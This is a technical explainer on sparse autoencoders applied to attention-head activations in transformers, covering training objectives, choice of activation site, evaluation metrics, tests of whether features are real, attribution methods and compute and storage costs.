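# Sparse autoencoders on attention-head activations: what they cost, what their features mean and how to tell whether the features are real

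## What is a sparse autoencoder on attention heads, and what would make its features real?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features, and researchers hope they are easier to understand than the raw numbers. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs. Most early work on language models applied SAEs outside the attention layers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) then applied them to the outputs of attention heads.

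In this field, "feature" can mean either a concept that the language model represents or an entry in an SAE's dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of SAEs from Google, calls the dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish the two. Here "feature" means a dictionary entry, which may or may not match anything in the model.

### Inside one attention layer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. The two kinds of layers are MLP layers, which process each position separately, and attention layers, which move information between positions. Much of the research on attention uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters. It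 has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, and its residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

The heads in a layer work in parallel. Leaving aside a normalisation step, each head multiplies the residual stream at a position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. In GPT-2 Small each of these has 64 numbers. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, $A_{ij}$ for current position $i$ and source position $j$. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

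$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

In the text "blackboard: shared black", a head at the second "black" might put a weight of 0.9 on the earlier "board". Its output $z$ is then 0.9 times the value vector of "board" plus small contributions from other tokens, and later layers can use this to predict "board" again. Heads that complete repeated sequences in this way are called induction heads.

The layer next joins the twelve $z$ vectors end to end, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and multiplies them by an output matrix, $W_O$. The product is the attention output, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that $W_O$ splits into one block per head, so that the layer's output is a plain sum:

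$$W_O\, z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, z^{h}$$

Attention SAEs usually take the concatenated head outputs as input, before $W_O$ is applied, partly because each head still has its own 64 dimensions in that vector. Multiplying by $W_O$ sums the contributions of all twelve heads in the same 768 dimensions.

### Why heads and neurons are hard to read

Many neurons and attention heads have more than one job. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic study that most later SAE work follows, describes a neuron in a small transformer's MLP layer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found a head in layer 10 that both copies digits from earlier in the text and helps to complete web addresses. Such units are called polysemantic, and we can infer little about what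 the model is doing from the fact that one is active.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (Here "feature" means a property that the model represents.) A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners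 of a pentagon.

Features that share dimensions interfere with one another. When five features are arranged as a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active, a reading along its neighbour's direction shows about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). If features are rarely active together, the network can filter out most of these false signals, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs the remaining interference. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in small artificial networks, but they thought it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Under a further hypothesis, called attention superposition, a single behaviour is spread over several attention heads.

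Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron that helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If it fires for only one of the four, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two unrelated tokens. So a polysemantic neuron alone is weak evidence for an underlying set of clean features.

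### The autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which adds them up. For an activation $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Training adjusts both matrices to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. For most layers of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues used dictionaries of 24,576 features, 32 for every dimension of the input. Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders over more powerful ways to learn a dictionary partly because they worried that a stronger method could find features that the model itself cannot access.

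A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have three numbers and the dictionary four directions, with all biases zero:

- $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$
- $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$
- $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$
- $d_4 = (-0.6, 0, 0.8)$

The activation to rebuild is $x = (5, 4, 0.5)$. Suppose that training has produced the encoder rows $(1, -0.75, 0)$, $(0, 1.25, 0)$, $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Multiplying each row by $x$ gives 2, 5, 0.5 and −2.6. If only the first two features stay on, the decoder returns

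$$2\,d_1 + 5\,d_2 = (2, 0, 0) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 4, 0)$$

which misses $x$ by 0.5 in the last place, a squared error of 0.25. The encoder needs weights of its own because the directions overlap. The plain dot product of $x$ with $d_1$ is 5 rather than 2, since part of $d_2$ points the same way.

An SAE needs some way to keep the number of active features small. Because it has more directions than the activations have dimensions, it could otherwise reconstruct every activation perfectly with features that are no easier to interpret. There are three usual methods.

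The oldest pairs a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, with an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

In the toy case the ReLU removes only the −2.6, so any further sparsity must come from the penalty. But the penalty reduces the strength of active features as well as their number. If a single feature of unit length is active and its correct strength is $a$, the loss $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature whose correct strength is 5 gets a strength of 4.5. This bias is called shrinkage. An SAE could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction, so training usually holds the directions at length one.

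In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the others. With $K = 2$, the toy SAE keeps 2 and 5 at full strength. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly, but that number is then the same for every token, however complicated the context.

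JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, below which its activation becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged. A threshold of 1 in the toy case removes the 0.5 and leaves the 2 and the 5 alone. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such SAEs with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their total strength:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

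Under this loss, keeping the third toy feature would reduce the error by 0.25 but add a penalty of $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss only when $\lambda$ is below 0.25. Because the number of active features changes only in whole steps, a slight change to a threshold usually leaves it the same and gives gradient-based training no signal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues supply an approximate gradient whenever a value falls within a narrow window around the threshold. They compared their SAEs with TopK SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and theirs reconstructed activations at least as well at equal sparsity.

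### The standard measurements

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. It measures sparsity, and two other numbers measure what the sparsity costs. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation, in the form that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

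A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than the average. This treats every part of the activation alike, including parts that have no bearing on the model's predictions. Loss recovered measures the effect on predictions instead. The researcher runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and records its cross-entropy loss (CE), a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formula, which in words is:

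$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zeros}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 4.0 with the activation replaced by zeros, and 3.2 with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, then the loss recovered is 80%. Kissane and colleagues report an L0 of 20 and 85% of the loss recovered for the concatenated head outputs of layer 5 in GPT-2 Small.

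The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on how much damage is done by replacing the activations with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream destroys nearly all of a model's ability to predict text, so even a poor SAE looks good by comparison, whereas zeroing one attention layer does only moderate damage. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Loss recovered is therefore a bad way to compare an attention SAE with a residual-stream one. Kissane and colleagues recommend reporting the raw losses as well.

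A dead feature is one that never activates over a long run of text. It takes up memory and training time and contributes nothing. The length of the run is a convention. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, while Kissane and colleagues set aside features that never activate over 100,000 inputs. Over the shorter run, features that are merely rare also count as dead, so shares of dead features from different studies are not directly comparable.

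Good scores on all of these measures would still leave open whether the features are real. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token. It could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by holding a separate entry for each, yet have no structure.

### Four meanings of "real"

Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some basic sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description that people apply afterwards. The question is difficult partly because a feature can be real in at least four ways, and it can pass the test for one but fail the test for another.

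The most modest claim about a feature is that its description fits where it fires. A feature labelled "Arabic script" should be active on Arabic script and little else (specificity), and it should not miss much of it (sensitivity). Bricken and colleagues tested such a feature in the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 98% at high activations and only 25% when the feature was barely on. The feature also missed some Arabic tokens, and on several of these a second Arabic feature fired instead. Checking only specificity can mislead. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" covers every one of those cases and earned a high automated score, although it also predicts activity on a great many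 tokens where the feature is inactive.

A feature's description can be accurate and still be about the text rather than the model. An SAE is trained only on activations, which carry information about the input whatever the network does with it. Even a transformer with random weights produces different vectors for Arabic and English tokens, so an SAE might well find an "Arabic" feature there. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem with the usual scores. High scores also don't show that the SAE learned its features, since Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of residual-stream SAEs at random values and still got interpretability scores close to those of normal training. Showing that a feature reflects what the model learned requires a comparison with a control of this kind, and examining where the feature fires is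 not enough.

Another test is whether a second training run finds the feature again. The weaker version of this test keeps the language model fixed and retrains the SAE from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The stronger version also retrains the language model. The Arabic feature passed this version when Bricken and colleagues found a counterpart in a second transformer, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two features' activations. A feature that recurs could still be an artefact of the data, because two runs can pick up the same regularity in the same text. Features that don't recur may also reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026),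 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable features have little individual effect but reflect a small region of activation space that appears in every run and that each run divides differently.

Finally, a feature may be real in the sense that the model's behaviour depends on it. Ablation tests this by setting the feature's activation to zero, running the rest of the model and seeing which predictions change. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. This is some evidence that the feature is real, because the SAE was trained only on the activations, not on their later effects. Kissane and colleagues removed features one at a time from attention layer 5 of GPT-2 Small while the model chose between two names to finish a sentence, and three features clearly affected the choice. A feature with an excellent description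 can fail this test if no later layer uses its direction, and removing a feature can also do damage that nobody can describe. The result applies only to the kind of text it was measured on, since a feature that affects the choice between two names may have no effect in a recipe.

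## Which activations should the autoencoder be trained on?

An SAE can be trained on any of the vectors that an attention layer computes: the queries, keys or values, the output $z$ of a single head, the concatenated head outputs, or the attention output.

Most public attention SAEs use one of the last two sites. Kissane and colleagues train on the concatenated head outputs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) does the same for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and McDougall and colleagues use the same site for the Gemma 3 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention output and covers all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the attention output, for GPT-2 Small.

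### One head or all of them

An SAE can also take the output of a single head. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate SAE on each head of GPT-2 Small and otherwise follows the recipe of Kissane and colleagues. Because each SAE covers only one head, a single attention pattern accounts for all of its features. A variant in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses head outputs as wide as the residual stream and labels each output with its most active feature.

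Kissane and colleagues joined the heads' outputs because a feature may be spread across several heads. For example, head A might respond in the same way to properties X and Y, and head B to X and Z. The strengths of the two responses are then (1, 1) for X, (1, 0) for Y and (0, 1) for Z. An SAE trained on head A alone receives the same input for X and Y, so it cannot separate them. A joint SAE can give each property its own direction. It could also rebuild (1, 1) as Y plus Z, but the pressure for sparsity favours using the single feature X over two active features. The joint dictionary entries are twelve times as long as those for one head, so training takes more compute.

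In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) give some evidence that real features are spread across heads in this way. They trained multitoken transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, on an 18-layer model. These transcoders find features at the source token and move each one to later tokens with its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When each feature could use only one head, it usually took two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked worse on inspection. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and the results come from a different kind of dictionary. Joining heads also carries the risk that a joint SAE will merge two heads that respond to the same text for separate reasons, because merging them saves an active feature whether or not later layers use the two together.

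### Value vectors, and features that span layers

If a feature can span heads, it might also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues looked for such features by training one SAE on the concatenated value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10 and one on those of both layers together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those contained the clearest induction heads. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined.

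They took this as significant evidence that attention representations cross layers. The size of the gain is less certain, because they combined the errors of the separate SAEs by adding the two normalised errors and dividing by √2. If a normalised error is a share of the layer's variance, and the two layers vary equally, the sum should be divided by 2 instead. Dividing by √2 would then overstate the separate SAEs' combined error by 41%.

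A joint SAE could also need half as many features for a fairly simple reason. A value vector is a linear function of the normalised residual stream at its token, and much of what the residual stream holds at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10. If heads in both layers read the same property, two separate SAEs would use two features for it where a joint SAE would use one. The result would then show that the layers share information, but not that their heads jointly carry out one operation.

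Jermyn and colleagues also used a two-layer value SAE to ask whether attention features come in distinct types. A head that completes one fixed phrase needs to move only one dimension of information, while induction needs many because it has to copy many different tokens. They described each feature by how strongly its direction draws on each head, then grouped features with similar profiles. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, which suggests a continuum, whereas two distinct types should have produced many small groups and a few large ones.

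Value vectors exist at every token, including tokens that no head attends to. A feature learned from them therefore describes information that a head could move, and we need the attention patterns to find out whether any head moved it. Head outputs don't have this drawback because they are already weighted by attention.

### Before or after the output matrix

Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features before and after $W_O$, because the attention output is a linear function of the concatenated head outputs. For a perfect reconstruction this is right. If $z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_k f_k d_k$, then

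$$W_O\, z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_k f_k\,(W_O\, d_k)$$

and the same features are active with the same strengths, each with a new direction. But SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and the loss determines which errors training will tolerate.

Let $e = z_{\text{cat}} - \hat{z}_{\text{cat}}$ be the error of an SAE on the head outputs. Its squared size is $\lVert e \rVert^2$. If we pass the same reconstruction through $W_O$, the squared error becomes

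$$\lVert W_O\, e \rVert^2 = e^\top W_O^\top W_O\, e = \sum_m s_m^2\,(r_m \cdot e)^2$$

Here the $r_m$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of head outputs (the right singular vectors of $W_O$), and $s_m$ is the factor by which $W_O$ scales $r_m$. The error on the head outputs is the same sum with every $s_m$ equal to 1. So an error along a direction that $W_O$ triples counts nine times as much after $W_O$ as before it, and an error along a direction that $W_O$ halves counts a quarter as much. Unless $W_O$ scales all directions equally, minimising the two losses can give different dictionaries.

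For example, suppose half of all tokens have property A, which gives the head output (2, 0), and the other half have property B, which gives (0, 3). An SAE with room for one feature, trained on the head outputs, learns B, because missing A gives a squared error of 4 on half the tokens, while missing B would give 9. If $W_O$ triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged, the attention outputs are (6, 0) and (0, 3). Missing A would then give a squared error of 36, while missing B gives 9, so an SAE trained on the attention outputs learns A.

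Real dictionaries are much larger but can still be too small for everything a model represents. Kissane and colleagues thought this was true of their dictionary of about 16,000 features for a two-layer model. An L1 penalty also differs between the sites. If all directions have length one, passing through $W_O$ multiplies a feature's activation $f_k$ by $\lVert W_O d_k \rVert$, and multiplies the penalty for using it by the same factor.

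*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) splits the variance of the attention output along any direction into two factors, the variance of the head outputs and the stretching by $W_O$. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the variance along the strongest output directions largely follows the head outputs, while the drop in variance among the weakest directions comes mainly from $W_O$. (This drop leaves the attention output with fewer effective dimensions than other sites, which matters for dead features.) I therefore expect the head outputs and the attention output to agree more on strong features than on weak ones.

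*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) gives a more general reason to doubt that a linear map leaves features unchanged. Whitening is a linear map that gives every direction the same variance, and it is meant to remove training's bias towards high-variance directions. The scaling in Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 does not remove this bias, because it multiplies the whole activation by a single number.

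The same broad kinds of feature seem to appear at both sites. Ge and colleagues used the same dictionary size on GPT-2 Small as Kissane and colleagues did for most layers, and both groups found induction features and features that depend on the word "and" when the model chooses between two names. Jermyn and colleagues also found induction features in attention outputs. These results support the expectation for prominent families of features. It is harder to tell whether individual features match, and Kissane and colleagues did not train SAEs after $W_O$ to check.

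Measuring an SAE's error after $W_O$ keeps it from depending on the scale of each head's output, which is partly arbitrary. If we double a head's value matrix and halve its block of $W_O$, the model's predictions don't change. But the same relative error in that head's output then adds four times as much to the squared error on $z_{\text{cat}}$, while the error after $W_O$ stays the same. Training on $z_{\text{cat}}$ has the advantage of keeping the heads separate. A researcher could get both advantages by feeding $z_{\text{cat}}$ to the SAE and measuring its error after $W_O$.

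### Tracing a feature to heads and tokens

Because each head has its own 64 places in $z_{\text{cat}}$, the direction $d_k$ of a feature splits into one slice per head, $d_k^h$. Kissane and colleagues score each head by the length of its slice relative to the total, which they call weight-based head attribution:

$$\text{share of head } h = \frac{\lVert d_k^h \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_k^{h'} \rVert}$$

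If a feature has slices of length 0.8 for head A, 0.6 for head B and zero for the rest, head A's score is 0.8/1.4, or 57%, and head B's is 43%. Calculating the score doesn't require any text, so it is a quick way to list the features that depend most on a given head.

The score is only a proxy for what the heads contribute. Doubling head B's values and halving its block of $W_O$, as above, would lengthen its slice to 1.2, while head A's stayed at 0.8. The shares would become 40% for head A and 60% for head B, although the model's behaviour would be unchanged. Multiplying each slice by its head's block of $W_O$ before taking the length would fix this. Many small slices can also distort the score. If one of twelve heads has a slice of length 0.95 and the other eleven have slices of length 0.094, the first head accounts for 90% of the total squared length but gets a share of only 48%.

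Direct feature attribution (DFA) works from the activation on a particular text. Before the SAE applies its bias and ReLU, the activation of feature $k$ at position $i$ is the dot product of its encoder row with $z_{\text{cat}}$. This splits by head, and then by source token $j$:

$$w_k \cdot z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_h w_k^h \cdot z_i^h = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_k^h \cdot v_j^h)$$

Take the same feature at the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black", with these invented numbers:

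| Head | Source token | Attention weight | $w_k^h \cdot v_j^h$ | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | "board" | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| A | "shared" | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| B | "board" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | ":" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 4.0. Head A contributes 3.5 of it, or 88%, although its weight-based share is 57%. By source token, "board" contributes 4.1 and "shared" contributes -0.1. Unlike the weight-based share, the actual contributions vary from text to text.

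DFA also works for SAEs on the attention output, since that is a sum over heads too. We only have to pass each head's output through its block of $W_O$ first. Splitting the decoder by head, however, requires $z_{\text{cat}}$. Jermyn and colleagues accordingly list the lack of a fixed assignment to heads as a weakness of attention-output features.

Kissane and colleagues extend DFA backwards through the model. A value vector is a linear function of the residual stream at its source token if we hold the normalisation fixed, and the residual stream is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. Recursive DFA therefore goes from a feature to its most important source token, then to an earlier attention layer and that layer's SAE features, and repeats from there. In "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", the researchers traced a layer 3 feature at "She" back to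 the token "anda", where they found one residual-stream feature for names ending in "anda" and another for "Amanda". The recursion cannot pass through MLP layers, which are not linear, and each SAE leaves some of the activation unexplained.

### What fixed attention patterns hide

Both forms of DFA hold the attention weights at the values they had on the text, so they show which tokens supplied a feature's activation but not why the head attended to those tokens. For example, one of Friedman and colleagues' features, from the first layer of GPT-2 Small, is active on "then" when "If" came earlier. DFA traces the activation to "If", but to explain why "then" attends to "If", the researchers had to compare the query from "then" with the key from "If".

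Holding attention weights fixed can also hide a token's influence altogether. Friedman and colleagues describe cases in which one token suppresses a feature by drawing attention away from another. Suppose that a feature promotes "English" after "speaks" and that the head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Vancouver", whose value has a dot product of 5 with the encoder. The contribution is 4.0. If "Montreal" is added to the text and takes 0.6 of the attention, the weight on "Vancouver" falls to 0.32 and its contribution to 1.6. If the value of "Montreal" has a dot product of zero with the encoder, DFA assigns it no influence, even though it caused the whole drop. Friedman and colleagues found such distractors as early as the first layer.

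Explaining attention weights means studying queries and keys, and SAEs can be trained on these too. *S3-Attention* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a TopK SAE on keys and also used it to encode queries, so that both share one set of features. To search long documents with little memory, the system records which features are active at each position and retrieves the passages that share features with the question. Combined with ordinary keyword search, it kept 99.4% of the score that Llama-3-8B gets with the full text. This shows that the features work as a search index, with some help from the keywords, but it doesn't show whether they explain attention.

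Squared error is a poor training objective for keys and queries because it makes an SAE capture differences that barely affect attention. For example, attention scores of 10, 2 and 0 give the first token more than 99.9% of the attention, and so do scores of 10, 3 and −4. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys to reproduce the attention pattern instead. In three layers of GPT-2 Small, dictionaries of 2,400 entries each reproduced the patterns closely, whereas a brief earlier trial with plain reconstruction had needed about 16,000. The method also shows which query features respond to which key features. Of some 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head, only 25,000 to 51,000 mattered for the pattern.

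Jermyn and colleagues had less success with a stricter design, in which each query feature can interact with only one key feature. They struggled to match the attention patterns closely with few active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) say the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Their own method doesn't use an SAE. It looks for small subspaces in which query and key features line up to produce a high attention score.

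## What does training cost?

The cost of an attention SAE comes from running the language model to produce activations, storing them or streaming them to the SAE, training, repeating the training with other settings, and explaining the features. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, training takes less than an hour on a data-centre GPU, but explaining the features can cost far more than training. Covering every layer of a larger model takes computing power and disk space that few groups outside industry have. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls the computation required a major barrier to wider use of SAEs, because researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer and often for several sites within it.

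### The arithmetic of one training run

An SAE with input width $d$ and $M$ features has two matrices of $d \times M$ weights each. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the encoder and decoder together need $4dM$ operations to rebuild one activation. Computing the gradients takes about twice as much again, since each matrix needs one product to work out how its weights should change and another to pass the error back. Over $T$ tokens this gives

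$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 12\, d\, M\, T$$

For GPT-2 Small, with $d = 768$, $M = 24{,}576$ and $T$ = 300 million, training on one layer takes about $7 \times 10^{16}$ operations. $M$ includes dead features, so if half the dictionary is dead, training takes twice as many operations per live feature.

The formula applies if the software computes every product, including those with inactive features. If only 20 features are active on a token, the decoder and all the gradients need only those 20 directions. The remaining computation is mainly the encoder's $2dM$, a sixth of the total. McDougall and colleagues used GPU routines that skip the zeros for their dictionaries spanning several layers, where the full calculation would have grown with the square of the number of layers.

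We can check the formula against a timing from Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues used eight TPUv3 chips, which are Google's AI processors, to process a batch of 4,096 activations for a 131,000-feature SAE in 45 milliseconds. The chips ran at 51% of their peak speed, so the batch took about $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ operations. If the SAE was reading the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, which is 3,584 numbers wide, the formula gives $2.3 \times 10^{13}$. At this speed, processing 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

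### Producing the activations

Running GPT-2 Small on one token takes about two operations per weight, or $1.7 \times 10^8$ in total, excluding the embeddings and the comparisons between tokens. Running it on 300 million tokens takes $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations, a little less than training one SAE. A single pass through the model produces the activations of all twelve layers, so twelve SAEs can share it. Training them takes about $8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and the shared pass adds only 6%. If each SAE has its own pass, which stops at that SAE's layer, the passes add about 40%.

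When the model is large and the dictionary is small, producing the activations takes more computation than training the SAE on them. The concatenated head outputs of Gemma 2 9B have 4,096 dimensions, so training an SAE with 16,384 features takes about $8 \times 10^8$ operations per token. Running the model as far as its middle layer takes about ten times as many. This is a strong reason to produce the activations only once when training several such SAEs.

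### Storing them, streaming them or reusing them

Activations take up $d \times T$ numbers per layer. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the GPT-2 Small example needs

$$768 \times 2 \times 300{,}000{,}000 \approx 460 \text{ GB}$$

for one layer and 5.5 TB for all twelve. The text itself, at two bytes per token, fits in 0.6 GB.

Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations at 32 bits. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one site in one layer took up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project took up about 20 pebibytes (22 million GB). Even so, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. Saved activations also let the team retrain SAEs with different settings. The difficulty was reading the data fast enough. SAEs are shallow and train quickly, so a single one on Gemma 2 9B needed more than 1 GiB per second from disk.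 The team built servers that read each part of the data once and passed it to several training runs.

Llama Scope generated activations during training instead of saving them first. The language model fills a buffer in memory, the SAE trains on the buffer's contents in random order, and the model refills the buffer when half is gone. One A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model this way. The paper estimates that saving the activations first would have required about 2 TB of storage and a disk speed of at least 500 MB per second. However, training a second dictionary size at the same site means producing the same activations again.

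A compromise is to store a smaller set of activations and train on it repeatedly. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested this on the residual stream of Llama-3.1 8B by fixing the length of training and varying the number of distinct activations. For a dictionary of about 32,000 features and 640 million training tokens, using 40 million distinct activations 16 times each brought explained variance to within 0.005 of the best run. With 1.28 billion training tokens, the smallest sufficient set grew from 20 million activations for 16,000 features to 160 million for 128,000. Across all runs, reusing activations cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

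If 40 million activations were also enough for the GPT-2 Small example, they would take up 61 GB instead of 460. The saving in compute is smaller, because training on a repeated activation costs as much as training on a new one. Koriagin and colleagues give the ratio of the old cost to the new as

$$\frac{T\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + T\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct activations and the two $C$s are the costs per token of running the language model and training the SAE. With $C_{\text{gen}} = 1.7 \times 10^8$ and $C_{\text{SAE}} = 2.3 \times 10^8$, the ratio is only 1.6.

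An SAE also can't learn about a property from reused activations if the stored set contains no examples of it. Suppose each token has a one-in-20-million chance of having some property, independently of the other tokens. A set of 40 million activations would contain about two examples on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. The full 300 million would contain about fifteen. Losing such a feature would barely change explained variance, because that is an average over all tokens.

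Reconstruction scores can hide the effects of training on less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with versions trained on 500 million. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered after 5 million activations was close to that of the full run. The paper also pairs each feature with its nearest counterpart in the full version and counts a match only if both the encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active features but lets the number vary between tokens, 2% of features matched at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28% and 47%.

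Paulo and Belrose found that many features fail to recur even when only the random initialization changes, so it is hard to say how far more data would raise these figures. Still, the rise from 2% to 29% is large enough to matter in practice. A few million activations may be enough to compare two designs by reconstruction error, but they are a poor basis for a claim about an individual feature.

### One dictionary or twelve small ones

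The joint SAE in the GPT-2 Small example has $2 \times 768 \times 24{,}576$ weights, or about 38 million. If we instead give each of the twelve heads its own SAE with 2,048 features, the total number of features is the same, but each feature's vectors have 64 numbers instead of 768. The twelve SAEs have 3.1 million weights in total, a twelfth as many, and the training compute falls by the same factor to $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations. Storing the activations takes the same space, since the twelve head outputs still contain 768 numbers in total. Running the language model also takes the same compute as before, and now accounts for almost all of the total. If we count a full pass through the model, the total compute for the layer falls by about half.

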